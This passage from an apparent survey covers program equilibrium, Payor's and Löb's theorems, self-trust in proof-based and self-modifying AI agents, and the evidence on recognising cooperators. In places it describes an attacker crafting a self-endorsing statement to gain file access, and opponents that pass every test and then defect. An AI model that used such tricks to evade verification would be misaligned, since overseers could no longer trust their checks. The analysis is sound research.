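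By the same reasoning, since somebody defects in world 2, somebody also defects in some world 3 visible from it. But □E is true in world 2, so everyone cooperates in every world visible from it, including world 3. This is a contradiction, so nobody defects in any world. Logicians know that whatever holds in every such arrangement of worlds also follows from necessitation and distributivity, so this proves the lemma.

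*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) interprets the worlds as levels of imagination. World 1 is reality, world 2 is a player's picture of its opponent, and world 3 is that imagined opponent's picture of the player. The contradiction appears two levels below reality, compared with four for the proof that uses Löb's theorem.

### Fairness as the absence of betrayal

With two players, Payor's condition is that A cooperates if and only if PA proves □A → B. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (2026) translates this into terms a player could use. To *betray* a player is to defect against it despite a proof that it cooperates. An event is *possible* if no proof rules it out. A fair player defects if and only if it is possible that its opponent will betray it.

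Suppose that Ann and Ben are both fair and that each knows the other's rule. Ann can reason as follows:

1. If there were a proof that I cooperate, there would be a proof that I do not betray Ben, because betraying him involves defecting.
2. Ben is fair, so he would then cooperate.
3. Ben therefore never defects when there is a proof that I cooperate, which means that he never betrays me.
4. I have just proved that Ben will not betray me, so I cooperate.

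Under FairBot's original rule, Ann might worry that Ben will defect because he worries that she will defect, and so on. Löb's theorem shows that these suspicions are unfounded, but it doesn't give her an obvious point to stop worrying. Here, she can establish that Ben won't betray her before she knows whether he will cooperate.

Part of the difficulty is now in the definition. A player with FairBot's rule clearly never betrays anyone, since it cooperates whenever there is a proof that its partner does. But even if it learns that its partner will not betray it, it still has to prove that the partner will cooperate before it cooperates itself, and that proof requires Löb's theorem.

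One commenter also found it odd to treat betrayal as entirely the opponent's choice. Ben can betray Ann only if there is a proof that she cooperates, and whether that proof exists depends on her.

The same discussion recasts the argument as a sequence of days, which is another form of Eisenstat's proof. A fair player defects today only if the other player betrayed it yesterday, meaning that the other defected yesterday even though the fair player had cooperated two days ago. So if Ann defects today, Ben must have defected yesterday even though Ann cooperated two days ago. But Ben would have defected yesterday only if Ann had betrayed him two days ago, so she would have to have both cooperated and defected that day, which is impossible.

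### The same behaviour as FairBot

Payor also proved that an agent with his two-player rule is unexploitable. If A cooperates, it has found a proof of □A → B. Anyone can check that proof, so there is a proof that A found it and therefore a proof that A cooperates. By the third fact about □, □A then has a proof. Combining this with the proof of □A → B gives a proof that B cooperates, and if PA is sound, B does cooperate.

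PA proves that if A cooperates, then B's cooperation has a proof, but it may be unable to take the last step and prove that if A cooperates, then B cooperates. Someone who trusts PA can draw that conclusion from outside PA.

Conversely, if there is a proof that B cooperates, there is a proof of □A → B, because a true statement follows from anything. A therefore cooperates exactly when there is a proof that B does, which is FairBot's rule. *Is there only one FairBot?* (2026) likewise treats the two definitions as equivalent. In two-player games, Payor's condition makes cooperation easier to understand without allowing agents to cooperate with anyone new.

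If all members of a group use the same proof system and any of them cooperates, there is a proof of □E → E. By Löb's theorem there is then a proof of E, so if the system is sound, everyone cooperates. No member can be exploited, but a single unconditional defector makes all the others defect. Regan's procedure would drop the defector and find the best plan for the rest. Critch's check is therefore better suited to projects that need every member, such as a stag hunt in which one deserter lets the stag escape. The members also have to agree beforehand on who belongs to the group, because their rules refer to everyone in it.

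*Is there only one FairBot?* asks whether every unexploitable program that cooperates with its copy must be equivalent to FairBot. A reply shows that this is true of the simplest programs, whose rules do not put one □ inside another or depend on how the opponent treats third parties. A slightly more complex program cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. This program is unexploitable and cooperates with its copy, but PrudentBot defects against it while cooperating with FairBot. The program would pass PrudentBot's second check only if PA+1 could prove its own consistency.

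Payor's approach also suggested a new version of PrudentBot that would not need an imaginary third player. The new program would cooperate only if it could prove that its opponent would cooperate given a proof that the program cooperates, and would defect given a proof that the program defects. But it cannot prove that FairBot would defect in the second case without assuming that its proof system is consistent. It would therefore defect against FairBot, and its inventor thought this problem seemed fatal.

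### Cooperating for reasons that others can check

Payor's proof that A cannot be exploited relies on the words "only if" in A's rule. If A sometimes cooperated when the rule's condition was not met, there might be no proof that A would cooperate, and an opponent could defect against A.

Hidden reasons can also prevent cooperation between two willing agents. The program CIMCIC looks for a proof that "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". FairBot cooperates only if it has a proof that the other program cooperates, so to find its own proof against FairBot, CIMCIC must show that its cooperation would always be provable. A version of CIMCIC that might also cooperate for hidden reasons could not show this.

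Payor fixes this by changing the statement to "if there is a *proof* that I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". FairBot's code guarantees this directly, so the agent finds a short proof of it and cooperates. FairBot can then prove that the agent cooperates. It no longer matters what FairBot would do if the agent cooperated for some other reason.

Payor extended this idea to groups in two ways. In one, each member checks whether a proof of its own cooperation would make all the others cooperate. Suppose there are three agents, A, B and C, and there is a proof that C cooperates. A and B then only have to satisfy each other, as in the two-player case, so both cooperate. A proof of C's cooperation would therefore make A and B cooperate, which is the condition C checks. So C cooperates, and so do A and B. The same argument works for larger groups if we remove one member at a time.

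In the other arrangement, the group agrees on a shared mechanism, such as a program or a leader. Every member cooperates if it can prove that the mechanism activates. The mechanism activates if it can prove that a proof of its activation would make everyone cooperate. The members' rules guarantee this, so it activates and they all cooperate. The logic is simpler because only one party has to resolve the circularity, but the whole group is at risk if that party checks carelessly or someone manipulates it. Payor does not clearly prefer either arrangement.

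### Could the condition be met for a bad reason?

DIMCID defects against everyone because an "if" statement with a false first part is true. The same rule might seem to make Critch's agents cooperate with anyone, because if an agent could prove that E has no proof, □E → E would hold trivially and the agent would cooperate. A commenter on Critch's post called this a "selfless and self-destructive property" and asked why any agent would adopt it.

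The reply is that a consistent system can never prove that E has no proof of any length. An inconsistent system would prove E, so proving that E has no proof would amount to the system proving its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. When a member of the group always defects, E has no proof, but the others cannot prove this, so they defect. Even according to this reply, "two different weirdnesses" may be cancelling each other out.

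This defence does not carry over directly to proofs of limited length. Duclaux and colleagues note that, for any fixed length, their system can prove that no proof up to that length reaches a contradiction. It could likewise check every string of up to a million characters and confirm that none proves E. An agent that checks the statement "if E has a proof of up to a million characters, then E is true" will therefore cooperate even when another member always defects, provided its search is long enough to include that confirmation.

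One sketch in the discussion of Critch's post avoids this by making the agent's own search the shorter one. For each length *i* up to its limit, the agent looks for a proof of up to *i* characters that its opponent will cooperate if there is a proof of up to *i* + *c* characters that the agent cooperates. The extra *c* characters are supposed to be enough to turn a successful search into a proof that the agent cooperates.

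If a proof of *i* characters showed that the agent's cooperation has no proof of *i* + *c* characters, the agent would find that proof and cooperate. Its cooperation would then have a proof of *i* + *c* characters, so a sound system can't contain the first proof. The sketch predicts that two agents of this kind cooperate if their limits are both high enough and otherwise both defect. It assumes that *c* is fixed, which may be optimistic, because Duclaux and colleagues' limit on the work needed to verify a proof grows with the proof's length.

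Critch suggested a different version, in which the agent searches for a long proof that "if *x* has a short proof, then *x*". If a short proof shows that *x* is true exactly when this search succeeds, Critch expects *x* to have a proof of medium length. But Critch had not worked out the lengths precisely, and a search that is too long would bring back the danger of cooperating with defectors. The argument from Löb's theorem is better established for limited proofs, because Critch proved a version of the theorem for them and Duclaux and colleagues checked its use for DupocBot in Lean.

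### Confidence instead of proof

*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) replaces proof with a high degree of confidence. Here □*x* means that the probability assigned to *x* is above some threshold, such as 90 per cent. Ordinary distributivity then fails, because somebody might be 90 per cent sure of *x* and 90 per cent sure that *x* implies *y*, but only 80 per cent sure of *y*.

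Payor's proof needs only a weaker rule. If the logic *proves* that *x* implies *y*, then anyone sufficiently confident of *x* is sufficiently confident of *y*. Line 1 is a tautology, so the logic proves it, and the rule then gives line 2. The lemma therefore still holds in logics of this kind, whereas Löb's theorem fails.

Members of a group can then have different thresholds. Suppose three agents have thresholds of 70, 80 and 90 per cent. Each considers the statement "if confidence that everyone cooperates is above 90 per cent, then everyone cooperates", and cooperates if its confidence in that statement exceeds its threshold. Confidence above 90 per cent exceeds all three thresholds, so the lemma applies and they all cooperate.

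This allows the agents to be unsure whether the group will cooperate, but the logic must still be able to prove that they follow these rules. Also, no program could calculate the required probabilities exactly. A note later added to the post describes its framing as "somewhat confused" but reaffirms some of its central ideas.

### Trust in groups of people

Critch's wording makes the lemma sound like a description of how people come to trust a group, but some of the words differ from their usual meanings. Under line 1, any group that cooperates is trustworthy, even if its members cooperated once by luck. In ordinary speech, we wouldn't call that group trustworthy. A group is also trustworthy in Critch's sense if nobody could ever prove that it will cooperate, though this gives people little reason to join it.

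Necessitation, the assumption that every member can verify whatever the argument establishes, is also unrealistic for people. In a real group, one person may follow the argument while another does not, or may follow it without knowing whether the others have. Some members may also doubt line 3, which states that the group will cooperate if it can verify its own trustworthiness. Reading the code establishes this for programs, but people have to judge one another's willingness to cooperate from what they say and do.

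The comparison is therefore only an analogy, not evidence that human groups form trust this way. It does suggest what members would need to find out about one another. Payor advises groups to have leaders whose reasoning the members can understand, and says members can partly rely on the judgement of colleagues they trust. Anyone who can't verify something important should tell the others, and a group that still cannot establish that it is trustworthy may have to break up and reorganize.

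## Why a reasoner cannot fully vouch for its own reasoning

FairBot and the members of Critch's groups cooperate when they find the right proof, so their checks are only as reliable as the proof system they use. If the system can prove false statements, FairBot may cooperate with a defector. A careful agent might therefore want to verify its proof system first, but it can only do so using that same system.

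### What a system can prove about itself

To establish its own soundness, PA would have to prove □φ → φ ("if φ has a proof, then φ") for every statement φ. By Löb's theorem, it proves this only for statements that it also proves outright. If PA is consistent, we get the following:

| Statement φ | Does PA prove φ? | Does PA prove □φ → φ? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Two FairBots cooperate with each other | Yes | Yes |
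| 0 = 1 | No | No |
| PA is consistent | No | No |

PA can therefore vouch for its proofs only where it has already settled the question.

An inconsistent system can prove its own soundness, because it proves every statement. Conversely, any system that contains PA and proves its own soundness is inconsistent, so such a proof is no reassurance. A FairBot that used an inconsistent system would find a proof that any opponent cooperates, so it would cooperate with everyone and get 0 against an unconditional defector.

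A stronger system can help up to a point. PA+1, which adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, can prove PA's consistency. But an agent that relies on PA+1 then has to ask whether PA+1 is consistent.

### Why FairBot does not need the guarantee

Löb's theorem limits self-trust, but it also explains why two FairBots cooperate. Their cooperation only requires PA to prove □φ → φ for one statement φ, that both of them cooperate. PA can prove this implication from their code alone, without proving that its proofs are reliable in general.

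FairBot also never has to reason from "this has a proof" to "this is true". It is programmed to cooperate once it finds and checks a particular proof. Duclaux and colleagues point out that nobody can confirm the programs' hypothesis that they will cooperate before the search ends, since the hypothesis is true only if the search succeeds.

Barasz and colleagues claim that nobody can exploit FairBot, "presuming that Peano Arithmetic is sound". That assumption comes from outside Peano Arithmetic (PA). PA cannot prove the claim even for an opponent that always defects, which is why PrudentBot's second check has to assume that PA is consistent.

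Even a sound system can lead an agent into trouble when endorsing a statement makes it true. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) considers a policy that endorses whatever it can prove. By Löb's theorem, if the policy can prove "if I endorse φ, then φ is true", it will endorse φ. Suppose φ is "this user may read the files", and endorsing φ grants the permission. If the policy can prove that, it will endorse φ and the user will gain access. An attacker could write such a statement. Soundness doesn't prevent this, because the endorsed statement is true. Two CupodBots defect against each other in much the same way.

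### Acting on someone else's proof

FairBot checks every proof itself. Relying on another agent's work is harder, as Weaver (2013) illustrates in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* with a machine called M. M may perform a certain action once it has verified a statement A. To save time, M builds an assistant, M′, that searches for proofs in the same system, and M′ reports that it has proved A.

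M knows that M′ reasons correctly within the system, so it can conclude that A has a proof. But it cannot conclude that A is true, because that step would need □A → A. To conclude A, M has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows how the check will turn out. M can have the same trouble with its own work if it has a short argument that a proof of A exists, but the proof itself is too long to write out.

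The obvious remedy, letting M act if it proves either A or □A, does not cover two cases that Weaver describes. In the first, M has proved "A is true or A has a proof" but has not proved either half, so the rule does not permit it to act.

In the second case, M needs a statement to hold for every number *n*. It may be able to prove that each instance has a proof and still be unable to prove the general statement. An example is "*n* does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". For any given *n*, either the instance is true and a calculation confirms it, or the system is inconsistent and proves everything. M can therefore show that each instance has a proof, but it cannot prove the general statement, which is that the system is consistent.

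We might instead let M ignore all references to proof in the statements it derives. This fails because PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1". Without the references to proof, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which amounts to saying that PA is inconsistent.

### A chain of weaker and weaker agents

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered a second agent that can act as well as prove theorems. Each agent acts only if it can prove that the action will achieve a goal. Before switching on the second agent, its successor, the first agent must prove that whatever the successor does will achieve the goal. Because the successor acts only on proofs, the first agent has to show that the successor's conclusions about the goal are true. If both agents use the same proof system,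 this requires the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out.

An agent thinking of rewriting its own code is in the same position. It wants to be sure that the new version will reason correctly, but it cannot show that even the current version does.

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be T₀ with the added assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and define T₂ and T₃ in the same way. An agent that starts with T₃ can then begin a short chain:

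| Agent | Its system | Strongest system in this series that it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| First | T₃ | T₂ |
| Second | T₂ | T₁ |
| Third | T₁ | T₀ |
| Fourth | T₀ | None |

Starting with a stronger system makes the chain longer, but each agent can still prove less than the one before, which is the opposite of what a self-improving agent would want.

This also prevents two agents from approving each other's reasoning. Suppose A's and B's systems each prove the other sound. A's system can verify that B's has such a proof, since checking a proof is only a calculation. Because A's system treats B's theorems as true, it can then prove its own soundness, so it must be inconsistent. Two FairBots avoid this problem because each needs only a proof about a single act of the other, without having to approve everything the other might conclude.

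Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to stop the descent in strength. By Weaver's account, each produces an endless chain of agents in which every agent can justify switching on the next and none falls below a chosen level of strength. Weaver calls the constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor", and thinks this is probably unavoidable unless the problem is changed.

### Assertible instead of true

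Weaver's own response separates truth from *assertibility*. A statement is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. The rules allow a step from A to "A is assertible", because anyone who has a proof can recognise it as one, but they do not allow the reverse step. A general rule allowing the reverse step would guarantee the conclusion of every proof at once, including proofs that had used the rule.

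Leaving out the reverse step avoids a paradox. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L is true, then it is not assertible, but by the permitted step it is also assertible. This is a contradiction, so L is false. With the reverse step, we could also show that L is not assertible, because if it were, it would be true. But this is L itself, so L would be both true and false. Without the reverse step, we can conclude only that L is false, which is harmless. For similar reasons, Weaver does not assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

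A system with these rules can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Weaver then changes M's instructions so that if M may take an action given A, it may also take that action given "A is assertible". When M′ reports a proof of A, M can conclude that A is assertible, so it may act without reading the proof. The same change handles the other two cases.

Assertibility guarantees less than truth does. Weaver proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false statement of arithmetic to be assertible, but consistency alone does not ensure this. Suppose M's arithmetic is PA with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. M would then prove that 0 = 1 has a proof, and so that 0 = 1 is assertible. Since everything follows from 0 = 1, every statement would be assertible, and M would have permission to do anything. Weaver's solution lets M rely on its own system,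 but someone outside still has to judge whether that reliance is justified.

For successors that can act, Weaver needs a more elaborate rule. The first agent may act if it proves that its action makes the statement "the goal is achieved" assertible through κ₁ layers, where two layers mean it is assertible that the statement is assertible. The second agent has the same rule with κ₂ layers, the third with κ₃, and so on without end. Each number is one more than the next (κ₁ = κ₂ + 1). Trusting the second agent's proofs adds one layer to its conclusion, which gives the κ₁ layers that the first agent's rule allows.

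No ordinary whole numbers fit this description, because counting down from any of them eventually reaches zero. But ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite set of these equations, and a proof can use only finitely many, so no contradiction arises. The agents' rules are effectively identical, because none of the numbers has a definite value.

This construction has a serious gap. Weaver's rules let every agent justify switching on the next one, even if no agent ever does anything else and the goal is never achieved. Weaver also offers a simpler option, in which the second agent can prove theorems but not act. The first agent then makes all the decisions, so it loses most of the benefit of having a successor.

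### Dropping one of the conditions

Löb's theorem depends on a self-referring sentence and three rules. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) applies the theorem to logics of knowledge and belief, in which □φ means that an agent knows or believes φ. The third rule, □φ → □□φ, then becomes *positive introspection*, which means that an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it.

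The most common logic of knowledge includes positive introspection and requires that whatever an agent knows is true. If the agent can form self-referring sentences, Löb's theorem then implies that it knows every statement, including false ones. The usual logics of belief have a similar problem, because they assume that an agent never believes a contradiction.

Ahrenbach's solution is to drop positive introspection, so an agent may know something without knowing that it knows it. It may believe something only if, as far as it can tell, it might know it. This seems realistic for people, who are often unsure whether what they believe amounts to knowledge.

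This change is not enough for knowledge, however. Ahrenbach keeps the rule that knowledge is true and the rule that agents know whatever the logic proves. The sentence "I do not know this sentence" then leads to a contradiction. If I knew it, it would be true, and then I would not know it. So I do not know it. But that is the sentence itself, so I have proved it and therefore know it. Philosophers call this the *paradox of the knower*, and it arises even without positive introspection. A logic of knowledge for agents that can form such sentences has to give up something else.

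The argument doesn't apply to belief, because beliefs can be false in Ahrenbach's logic. An agent can believe "if I believe φ, then φ is true" without believing φ, which would be impossible if Löb's theorem applied to belief.

Ahrenbach leaves open whether such agents would cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The usual proof that two FairBots cooperate needs the third rule. Payor's lemma does not, so these agents could cooperate by using Critch's rule for groups, with belief in place of proof, if their logic could prove that they follow it. However, Payor's argument that nobody can exploit such an agent would no longer apply, because it uses the third rule.

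### Trusting oneself to a degree

Another response is to replace certainty with high confidence. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day as it proves more theorems. Its probabilities work like market prices for shares that each pay $1 if a particular statement is true. The reasoner is called a *logical inductor* if no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

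A logical inductor gradually comes to trust PA from experience. If PA is consistent, then for any computable rule that sets a maximum proof length for each day, however fast the lengths grow, the inductor's probability that no proof within that day's limit leads to a contradiction approaches 1. It can learn to trust stronger systems in the same way. But its probability that PA has no contradiction of *any* length never approaches 1, because PA's axioms do not settle that question.

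The inductor can also trust its own future judgement. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same theory, starts from this condition:

Pr_now(φ | Pr_later(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*

If the reasoner learns that it will later give φ a probability above *p*, it should now give φ a probability of at least about *p*. This principle replaces "if I prove φ, then φ is true" with "if I become confident of φ, then φ is probably true".

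As it stands, the condition is too strong, because it fails for the sentence "tomorrow I will give this sentence a probability below 80 per cent." If the reasoner learns that tomorrow's probability will be above 80 per cent, it knows the sentence is false. It should then give the sentence a probability near 0, but the condition requires about 80 per cent.

The solution is to blur the threshold. Suppose the blurred zone runs from 80 to 82 per cent. A later probability of 82 per cent or more counts fully as above the threshold, 81 per cent counts half, and 80 per cent or less doesn't count at all. On troublesome sentences like this one, a logical inductor settles on probabilities extremely close to 80 per cent, so they hardly count and cause no problem. With this change, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors trust their future beliefs.

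This kind of trust could be enough for a stag hunter, who needs only 75 per cent confidence in the partner. But the theorem is about a reasoner's own future beliefs, so the hunter would still need a reason to trust somebody else in the same way. The guarantee also holds only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes. An inductor would still meet the definition if someone set all its probabilities to zero on the 23rd day. An agent that has to decide on a particular day therefore has no assurance that its confidence is justified then. The method is also very inefficient and doesn't tell an agent how to make decisions.

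### Recent work on trusting a successor

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) return to the problem of successors, this time with agents that reason probabilistically, for which Löb's theorem fails. They say one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. The two may be the same agent at different times, or an AI system and a person.

Demski and colleagues study agents that use *updateless decision theory*, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. They first consider an agent that chooses its responses to every possible situation at once. If its results depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks, it has nothing to gain by modifying itself. But this involves little trust, because the agent has already made all its decisions in a single calculation.

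In a more realistic version, the agent makes each decision when the time comes. It knows what method its later self will use to choose, but not what the choice will be. Demski and colleagues show that this agent also has no reason to prefer modifying itself, but they need much stronger assumptions. They assume that each modification can change the agent's response to only one situation, and that the agent can judge the value of its later choice as accurately as if it knew what the choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They describe their results as sketches and hope that a theory based on logical induction will allow weaker assumptions.

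Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose replacing proofs with arguments that can be overturned. A program called a heuristic estimator would give its best guess based on the arguments so far, treating two facts as unrelated until an argument showed a connection. It would give an answer even before receiving any arguments, whereas a proof system leaves a question open until somebody finds a proof.

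An estimator of this kind can be confident and wrong. If it treats "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 1 is prime" as unrelated, it will conclude with probability 1 that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring numbers are both prime. But one number in each pair is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The estimator would correct itself once it received this argument, but its earlier probability did not indicate the error. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that had all the basic properties they wanted.

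Developers of self-improving AI systems have mostly given up on proof. In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the *Gödel machine*, a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, find that practical systems use statistical estimates or test scores instead. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own code but relies on external benchmarks to test whether a change helped. A benchmark tests a new version only on chosen tasks, whereas Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents needed a guarantee covering every action their successors might take.

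## How much must be seen before cooperation pays

In a program game, each program reads all of its opponent's code. Most agents have less evidence about each other. A person judges a stranger by face and manner, and someone dealing with a program may be able to test it but not read its code. Whether partial evidence can support conditional cooperation depends on the payoffs and on how common cooperators are.

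### Gauthier's condition

Gauthier's table of payoffs assumed that everyone could see everyone else's disposition. In *Morals by Agreement* he also considers people who are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty. Three numbers then decide whether it pays to be a constrained maximizer:

- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate.
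- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximizer takes a straightforward maximizer for one of its own kind and cooperates, while the other defects.
- *r* is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.

In every other encounter both players defect and get 1. A constrained maximizer meets its own kind with probability *r*, and gains 1 if they recognise each other. It meets a straightforward maximizer with probability 1 − *r*, and loses 1 if the other fools it. Its average payoff is therefore

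1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*.

A straightforward maximizer does better than 1 only when it fools a constrained maximizer, which brings it 3. Its average payoff is

1 + 2*rq*.

The first is larger than the second when

*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*.

The 2 reflects that fooling a cooperator adds twice as much to the payoff as mutual cooperation does. The last term, the number of defectors per constrained maximizer, accounts for the losses from being fooled.

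If half the population are constrained maximizers, they must recognise each other more than 3 times as often as defectors fool them for cooperation to be worthwhile. If only one person in ten is a constrained maximizer, the ratio must exceed 11. Even if constrained maximizers always recognise each other, defectors must then fool them less than about 9 per cent of the time.

Suppose that *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, a ratio of 4. If constrained maximizers make up half the population, they average 1.3 and straightforward maximizers average 1.2. If constrained maximizers make up a tenth, they average 0.9 and straightforward maximizers average 1.04. The two dispositions do equally well when constrained maximizers make up a third. Choosing a disposition is therefore like a stag hunt, in which each person should join the cooperators only if enough others have. With a ratio of 2 or less, constrained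 maximization would do no better than straightforward maximization even if everybody else were a constrained maximizer.

Gauthier's calculation leaves out cases in which only one of two constrained maximizers recognises the other, so that one exploits the other by accident. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) extends the argument to cover these cases. Such accidents change little with the payoffs used here. If each player recognises the other independently with probability *s*, a constrained maximizer averages 1 + *s* against its own kind, because it gets 3 by accident as often as it gets 0. The condition is then the same with *s* in place of *p*.

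A more serious objection, from Franssen, is that the argument may apply only to one person joining a population that follows fixed rules. If the others are also choosing their dispositions, the newcomer cannot take *r* as given.

### Can people spot a cooperator?

In 1993, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether strangers can predict each other's choices. Their 99 participants talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that they would play a Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the other two. They could make promises, but nobody could enforce them. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0 dollars, so a defector had good reason to seem cooperative. Each participant predicted what the other two would do, and these 198 predictions were more accurate than chance.

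*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) combines this experiment with two replications, one by Jeannette Brosig and one by Lawrence Reed and colleagues, and three new studies. It measures accuracy by an *odds ratio*, which is the odds that a player predicts cooperation from someone who cooperates, divided by the odds that a player predicts it from someone who defects. A ratio of 1 means that the predictions are no better than chance.

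| Study | Participants | Conversation | Odds ratio | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 143 | 10 minutes, in pairs | 2.6 | 1.7 to 4.0 |
| Sparks and colleagues, first study | 60 | 25 minutes, in groups of 3 or 4 | 0.9 | 0.5 to 1.7 |
| Sparks and colleagues, second study | 84 | 30 minutes, in groups of 3 | 2.2 | 1.0 to 4.6 |
| Sparks and colleagues, third study | 158 | 10 to 20 minutes, in groups of 2 or 3 | 4.0 | 1.7 to 9.5 |
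| All six experiments | | | 2.2 | 1.3 to 3.6 |

The first of the new studies found no ability to predict. Sparks and colleagues suggest that people may have had too little time with each partner because the groups were larger. They left out participants who openly promised to defect, whose partners had always predicted their choices correctly.

An odds ratio of 2.2 is a real effect, but a small one by Gauthier's standard. Someone who trusts half the defectors they meet would trust about 69 per cent of cooperators, which is only 1.4 times as many. The required ratio is 3 when half the population are constrained maximizers. Being more suspicious raises the ratio a little, but never above 2.2. To reach even 2, the minimum when nearly everyone is a constrained maximizer, people would have to trust fewer than 8 per cent of defectors. The participants in these studies tended instead to expect too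 much cooperation.

This comparison is rough, because people who cooperate in a laboratory are not necessarily constrained maximizers, and the true odds ratio could be well above 2.2. Still, the experiments provide little evidence that a short conversation lets people see enough for Gauthier's argument to work.

People did worse when they did not know a game was coming. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), 105 students chatted in groups of three for ten minutes before learning about the Prisoner's Dilemma. The students then guessed how the others had acted towards them. They were right 109 times out of 206, and chance would have given about 108. In 87 per cent of cases, a student's guess about another person matched the student's own choice towards that person.

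This could mean that people cannot recognise cooperators without hearing them talk about the game. In an announced game, a listener can judge whether a promise is sincere, which Manson and colleagues describe as detecting liars rather than defectors. But the students made their own choices before guessing, so they may have adjusted their guesses to justify those choices.

Outsiders who watched the conversations on video did only slightly better. Those who watched without knowing about the game got 228 of 409 guesses right, against about 210 expected by chance, and the difference was not quite statistically significant. Those who knew what to look for got 213 of 411, against about 207.

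### Could defectors copy the signs?

Even if people can recognise cooperators now, it is unclear why this ability would last. Suppose that most constrained maximizers have some visible sign, such as the green beard in Wärneryd's example, and few defectors do. A defector born with the sign gets 3 instead of 1 from cooperators who would otherwise have defected. If successful types have more offspring, defectors with the sign will multiply. As they do, *q* rises towards *p*, until constrained maximizers do worse than defectors and the sign is useless as evidence.

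Frank replies that the signs are part of the emotions that make people cooperate. Sympathy and gratitude lead people to be generous when it does not benefit them, and also produce expressions that are difficult to fake. As evidence for this view, Wärneryd cites the psychologist Paul Ekman's report that lying is difficult because involuntary facial expressions can give a liar away.

Suppose a defector can copy the sign perfectly by giving up *k*, so that people trust it exactly as often as they trust a constrained maximizer, with probability *p*. Both then benefit equally from other people's cooperation and differ only in what they give up. The constrained maximizer gives up 1 each time it cooperates, which it does with probability *p*, while the mimic gives up *k*. Constrained maximizers therefore do better than mimics only if *k* is greater than *p*, however many mimics there are.

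However, the sign need not stay hard for defectors to fake. Manson and colleagues point out that any mutation that let defectors produce it as easily as cooperators do would eventually spread. Frank's account explains why honest signs might exist at a given time, but it still needs a reason why evolution could not separate the expression from the emotion. A less stable possibility is an arms race in which defectors become better at deceiving and others become better at detecting them, which could produce frequent cooperation with occasional exploitation.

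The evidence about particular signs is mixed. Reed and colleagues found that people who smiled more while promising to cooperate were more likely to cooperate than people who showed contempt. Other researchers had linked defection to crossing one's arms, leaning back, and touching one's hands or face. Manson and colleagues coded the same four gestures and found that they predicted neither who would defect nor whom others suspected. In one of their analyses, students were more likely to expect cooperation from people with stronger psychopathic traits, as one would expect if some defectors are good at seeming friendly.

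### Programs that are unsure whom they face

Copying a sign works because it leaves the observer's evidence unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues make this idea precise with a version of the program game in which each program receives a *belief* about its opponent instead of reading its opponent's code. The belief lists the programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. The opponent's actual program determines the belief, but different programs may produce the same one.

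A program in this game considers each possible opponent in turn and works out whether it would cooperate if it were sure of facing that one. It then adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called its *caution*. Suppose DupocBot, which cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will, assigns a probability of 0.6 to a copy of itself, 0.3 to an unconditional cooperator and 0.1 to an unconditional defector. If the limit on proof length is high enough, it would cooperate with the first two, so it cooperates if its caution is 0.9 or less. If the opponent then turns out to be the defector, DupocBot gets the worst payoff, which no opponent could inflict on it if it had full information.

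Cooperation depends on whether a player can change what its program does without changing what the opponent learns. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program it submits and any belief that program receives, the player could replace it with one that looks the same to the opponent and takes any action the player likes. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations and do not randomize, the program game has exactly the same equilibrium outcomes as the original game.

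Suppose two programs are in equilibrium but one player's action is not a best reply to the other's. That player could switch to a lookalike program that plays a best reply. The opponent's program would receive the same belief as before and act the same way, so the player would gain, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. Conversely, the original equilibria remain equilibria here, as they do in the ordinary program game.

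In a Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is then the only possible outcome. A stag hunt would keep both its equilibria, because a hunter whose partner hunts stag has no reason to deviate, even if the deviation would go undetected.

The theorem allows for cooperation without detailed information. Wärneryd's two classes were enough, because a player could not switch to defecting against a cooperator without changing class. By contrast, the results of thousands of tests on an opponent's program may be useless if the opponent can replace it with another that passes every test and then defects.

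### An experiment with eight programs

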